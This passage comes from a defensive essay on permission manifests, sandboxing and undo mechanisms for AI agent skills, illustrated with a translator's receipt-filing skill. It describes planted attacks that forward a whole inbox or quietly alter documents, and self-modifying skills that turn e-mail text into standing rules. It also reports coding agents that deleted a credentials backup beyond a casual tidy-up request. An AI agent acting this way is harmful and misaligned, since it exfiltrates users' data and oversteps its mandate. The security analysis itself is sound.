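So about half of the attacks that had worked before still worked. The test automatically approved every declared permission that called for confirmation, and Pan and colleagues argue that real users would stop more attacks by refusing some of these permissions. That is possible, but users who approve more than nine in ten requests might not stop many attacks, and refusing legitimate requests would lower the completion rate further.

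The manifests were also unusually good because two researchers studied each skill separately and then resolved their disagreements. An agent drafting its own manifest may do worse. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a test called AuthBench in which leading models both withheld access that a task needed and granted access it didn't need.

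TRUSS's results support test-running a skill as well as reading it. Zhang and colleagues used 84 pairs of skills, each with a clean skill and a copy containing a planted attack. A language model asked for a direct verdict caught 19% of the bad copies. Inspecting the files against the safety rules caught 94%, but nearly one in five of the warnings were about clean skills. With the test run added, TRUSS caught all the bad copies and raised no false alarms.

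Repairing skills proved harder than spotting bad ones. On a separate set of 155 cases, repair cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 19.4% when the agent used GPT-5.5, and from 46.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4. TRUSS also wrote skills for 187 tasks, and all passed the safety evaluation, but that evaluation consisted of three controlled tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which situations the trial covers. A trial mailbox without a foreign hotel bill would not expose flaw A.

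All these safety tests involved deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often either system would catch a mistake like flaw B, where an agent deletes e-mail because it misunderstood the request.

### Why current skill formats fall short

The Agent Skills specification defines "allowed-tools", a field in a skill's SKILL.md file, as an optional, experimental list of tools that are "pre-approved to run". The list doesn't have to name everything the skill can reach, and leaving a tool off doesn't forbid it, so a translator who opens her skill's file would be wrong to take the field for a manifest.

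The field can even reduce her protection. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code uses any listed tool without asking until the user sends the next message. The page shows how to list a skill's own script. If the translator's agent listed the receipt script, Claude Code would run it, including its deletions, without asking her.

Claude Code also has a "disallowed-tools" field, which removes tools while a skill is active. But the field isn't part of the shared standard, and its effect ends when the user sends their next message. It is also too coarse for the receipt skill. The skill's script runs through the tool for typed commands, so removing that tool would stop the whole script, not just the deletions.

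Another field, "compatibility", can include a note that a skill needs the network, but the field is free text and Claude Code doesn't act on it. Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified" soon after its release. Its brevity makes skills easy to write and probably helped the format spread, but it gives a system nothing to enforce.

### What published skills can reach

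In *Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues measured the amount of access that skills involve. They had a language model read every file in 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, then ran nearly all of the listings in a sandbox.

| What the files indicate the skill can do | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Run commands on the computer | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
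| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Read passwords or other credentials | 13% |

Seven in ten listings had at least one capability that the researchers considered elevated, but only 5.4% looked malicious or suspicious. A marketplace that screens for malicious skills will therefore pass many that aren't malicious but can do serious damage by accident. By a rough count, 3% could modify themselves, as the receipt skill does under flaw C.

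Users could seldom learn any of this from the "allowed-tools" field. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 declared any tools. Among those, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't need (some did both), and 22% matched the skill. The field has no term for reading passwords, so even a careful author couldn't have declared that.

These figures describe what skills could do, and one trial run tests only part of a skill. Just 8% of the listings ran a command in the sandbox. The sample also left out the most popular skills and the unused ones. The company behind the study makes the scanner that produced the results, and no outsider evaluated it.

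Li and colleagues cite an older finding from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) that 26.1% of skills had at least one vulnerability. Liu, Wang and colleagues, who wrote that paper, collected the skills in December 2025 and calculated the percentage from the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short skills and others they couldn't use.

Liu and colleagues define vulnerability broadly, to include deliberate data theft, careless code, and habits that only increase risk, such as requesting more access than necessary. About 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested malice. When they compared their scanner with expert judgements of 200 skills, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. Allowing for these errors, they put the true rate of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%. That is a reasonable estimate for an early,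 unvetted market, but it is weak evidence about skills that people's own agents write.

A skill scanner like this one could still help the translator by reading the script for her, but it is best at recognising known patterns. Liu and colleagues' scanner missed harmful actions described in innocent terms and code that acted only under certain conditions. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that another scanner missed a case in which text fetched during installation became standing instructions for later sessions. Flaw C creates a similar risk, because text from an e-mail could become a rule.

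### Students who trusted a harmless script

People who can read code may overlook an extension's authority for a different reason. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a November study of an exercise in two cybersecurity courses. The students examined three skills with harmless scripts but risky instructions and settings.

- One saved assignment reminders by adding them to its own SKILL.md, where they could direct the agent in later sessions.
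- Another treated related follow-up actions as already approved during routine maintenance.
- A third kept the agent running after the work session had ended.

The students wrote down whether to approve each skill, require changes or reject it. They then ran a scanner and could revise their answer. When they found nothing wrong in a script, they tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. They needed guidance to ask what they would be authorising the agent to do.

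Of the 22 students, 11 answered surveys before and after the exercise. Their average confidence in deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill rose from 3.3 to 4.4 out of 5. But the students rated themselves, and Wen and colleagues didn't collect the worksheets, so the researchers can't tell whether the students' decisions improved. They also can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of the teacher.

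The reminder skill has almost the same problem as flaw C. The translator might be less likely to miss it, since she can't read the script and has only the instructions to read. But she would have no reason to connect the setting "persistence=true" with an agent that keeps running in the background, a connection one student admitted missing. A manifest should use words like "keeps running after you close the program".

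### A manifest for the receipt skill

A manifest that the translator can read might look like this.

```
receipt-filing                    approved version: 1

MAY       read messages in the inbox
          create new PDFs in Documents/Receipts
          add rows to expenses.xlsx

MAY NOT   delete, move or send e-mail
          change or delete any other file
          contact any server except the mail server
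          change this skill or this list

RUNS      only when the user asks
EXPIRES   30 June 2027
```

The "may not" lines are for the user, because people often overlook what a description leaves out. A system that blocks everything undeclared doesn't need them.

The manifest doesn't prevent flaw A, because the folders for March and April are both inside Documents/Receipts and the script can file the Lisbon bill in either. She still has to try the skill on a bill whose date she knows.

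Flaw B can no longer make her lose any e-mail, because the script saves the PDF but fails when it tries to delete the message. If the agent had instead listed "delete messages after filing" in the manifest, she would have seen that line before approving the skill, so in either case she gets to decide whether the script can delete messages.

This protection requires a system that can allow reading mail without also allowing deletion. If the script logs in with her ordinary password, the mail server may let it do both. Zhao and colleagues propose a gateway that holds the password and carries out only approved operations, so the skill never has full access to the account.

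The manifest also stops flaw C, provided the limit applies to the agent as well as to the script, because the agent, not the script, edits SKILL.md. When a receipt doesn't fit, the agent would have to propose a new version of the skill, which would go through the five steps again. If that happens too often, she could let the agent add entries to a separate list of senders and expense categories. Wen and colleagues recommend a similar change for the reminder skill. A separate file helps only if the agent treats its contents as data, because if the agent follows instructions it finds there, the new file has flaw C too.

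She can also check, without reading any code, whether the manifest lists more permissions than the skill needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that removes one permission, runs the same task again, and checks whether it still succeeds. If the skill still puts her ten test receipts in the right places without permission to delete mail, it doesn't need that permission for the job. A failed run is weaker evidence that the permission is needed, since the task may have failed for another reason. The skill may also work without either one of two permissions but fail without both, because one may substitute for the other.

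### What a manifest leaves open

A skill can misuse a permission it needs. Pan and colleagues found such misuse among the attacks that got past SkillGuard. One attack directed an e-mail skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The skill already had permission to send mail, so SkillGuard did not block it. Another changed politically sensitive words in a document, using the same access as an ordinary edit.

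Narrower permissions would prevent some failures. For example, an e-mail skill could be allowed to write only to particular people. But no list of permissions can allow every good edit while blocking every bad one, or keep an extension from confusing March with April.

Harmless permissions can also become dangerous in combination. *Scan Before You Install* notes that permission to read data doesn't limit where a program sends it. A skill that may read the translator's mail and upload files to a website could publish her mail. Pandey and colleagues found 397 listings that could both read credentials and reach the network. Zhao and colleagues propose labelling data by its source, so that the system could stop a skill from sending inbox text to a website even if the skill had permission to read mail and upload files. That is still a proposal, but a checker could already warn about risky pairs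 of permissions in a manifest.

Whether a permission is excessive also depends on the task. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) attributes this finding to SkillScope, another system for restricting skills. The translator's agent needs to send mail to forward receipts to her accountant, but not to file them. A single manifest that covers both tasks will be too broad for filing. Splitting the skill in two would solve this, but she would have to approve another request.

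Those requests could easily become routine. SkillGuard asks the user about any permission in its "dangerous" class, which includes writing a file. That class made up 53% of the permissions in Pan and colleagues' sample of marketplace skills. If saving a PDF produces the same warning as deleting a mailbox, the translator will soon approve both without looking, as many phone users did. A better design would let a skill write new files in its own folder without asking and keep the warnings for deletions, payments and messages.

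A non-expert user may also misunderstand the list of permissions, as phone users did. An engineer would understand "Contact any server except the mail server", but she may not know whether looking up an exchange rate counts as contacting a server. Pandey and colleagues suggest showing users an independently produced profile of what a skill can do, but leave open whether this would help them decide. No one seems to have tested manifests for home-made skills on people who can't program.

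Finally, someone has to set up the sandbox by choosing the folders the skill can see, the servers it can contact and the accounts it can use, then making sure the agent still works. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test of coding agents under such restrictions, in which the agent sees each limit only as an ordinary failure, such as a connection that won't open. A user who sees that error can't easily tell whether the sandbox caused it or the script is broken. The quickest fix is to grant full access, which removes the protection.

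Agent makers should therefore do most of this work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the duty of isolating agents to whoever controls the product people use. A company can set sensible limits once for mail, documents and spreadsheets, and the translator then only has to choose the folder.

### Undoing what got through

Some bad extensions will pass every check, so the translator also needs a way to undo them. Version history is the simplest protection. A skill is a folder of ordinary files, and a system can save a copy each time one of them changes. She can then reverse a change without understanding it. If the receipts came out right in May and wrong in June, she can return to the May version.

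The system also has to keep track of which version she approved. TRUSS gives each version a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents, so that a result for one version can't be mistaken for a result for another. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) extends this idea to the other software a skill relies on, with a check that the version in use is the one that received permission.

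A skill can change without any edit to its own files. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,871 listings relied on outside software, and 99% of these didn't specify an exact version for at least one such component. The receipt script might use a free component to create PDFs and pick up a new release of it next month. Restoring May's script would then not restore May's behaviour unless the history includes that component.

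Her data needs separate protection. The system can move e-mails to a bin instead of erasing them, and copy the expenses sheet before each run. How much this saves depends on how soon she notices. If a skill deletes *r* messages a week, the bin keeps them for *k* weeks, and she notices after *t* weeks, the number she loses for good is

*r* × (*t* − *k*), if *t* is longer than *k*.

If the skill deletes five messages a week and the bin keeps them for four weeks, she loses nothing as long as she notices within that time. If she notices after ten weeks, 30 messages are gone. If she only looks for the originals when she prepares her tax return, more than 200 could be gone. For a skill that runs in the background, the bin should keep messages at least as long as she goes between checks.

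Like people, agents overlook a file's value until they need it. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three agents also deleted an old-looking backup of passwords and similar credentials. A bin would have made the backup easy to restore, but agents often delete files with typed commands, which usually bypass the bin. The program running the agent would have to intercept those commands and move the files to the bin instead.

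Other harms can't be reversed. The translator can change a password that a skill has leaked, but if it leaks her clients' names to a stranger, she can't make them private again. She also can't take back a sent message, and she can recover a payment only if the bank or the recipient cooperates.

Zhao and colleagues propose letting an agent carry out low-risk, reversible actions by itself but requiring a person's explicit confirmation for risky or irreversible ones. Under that rule, the receipt skill could run without prompts once the translator had accepted its manifest, because it only adds PDFs and rows that she can remove. A skill that pays invoices would need her confirmation for each payment, and the request should show the recipient and the amount.
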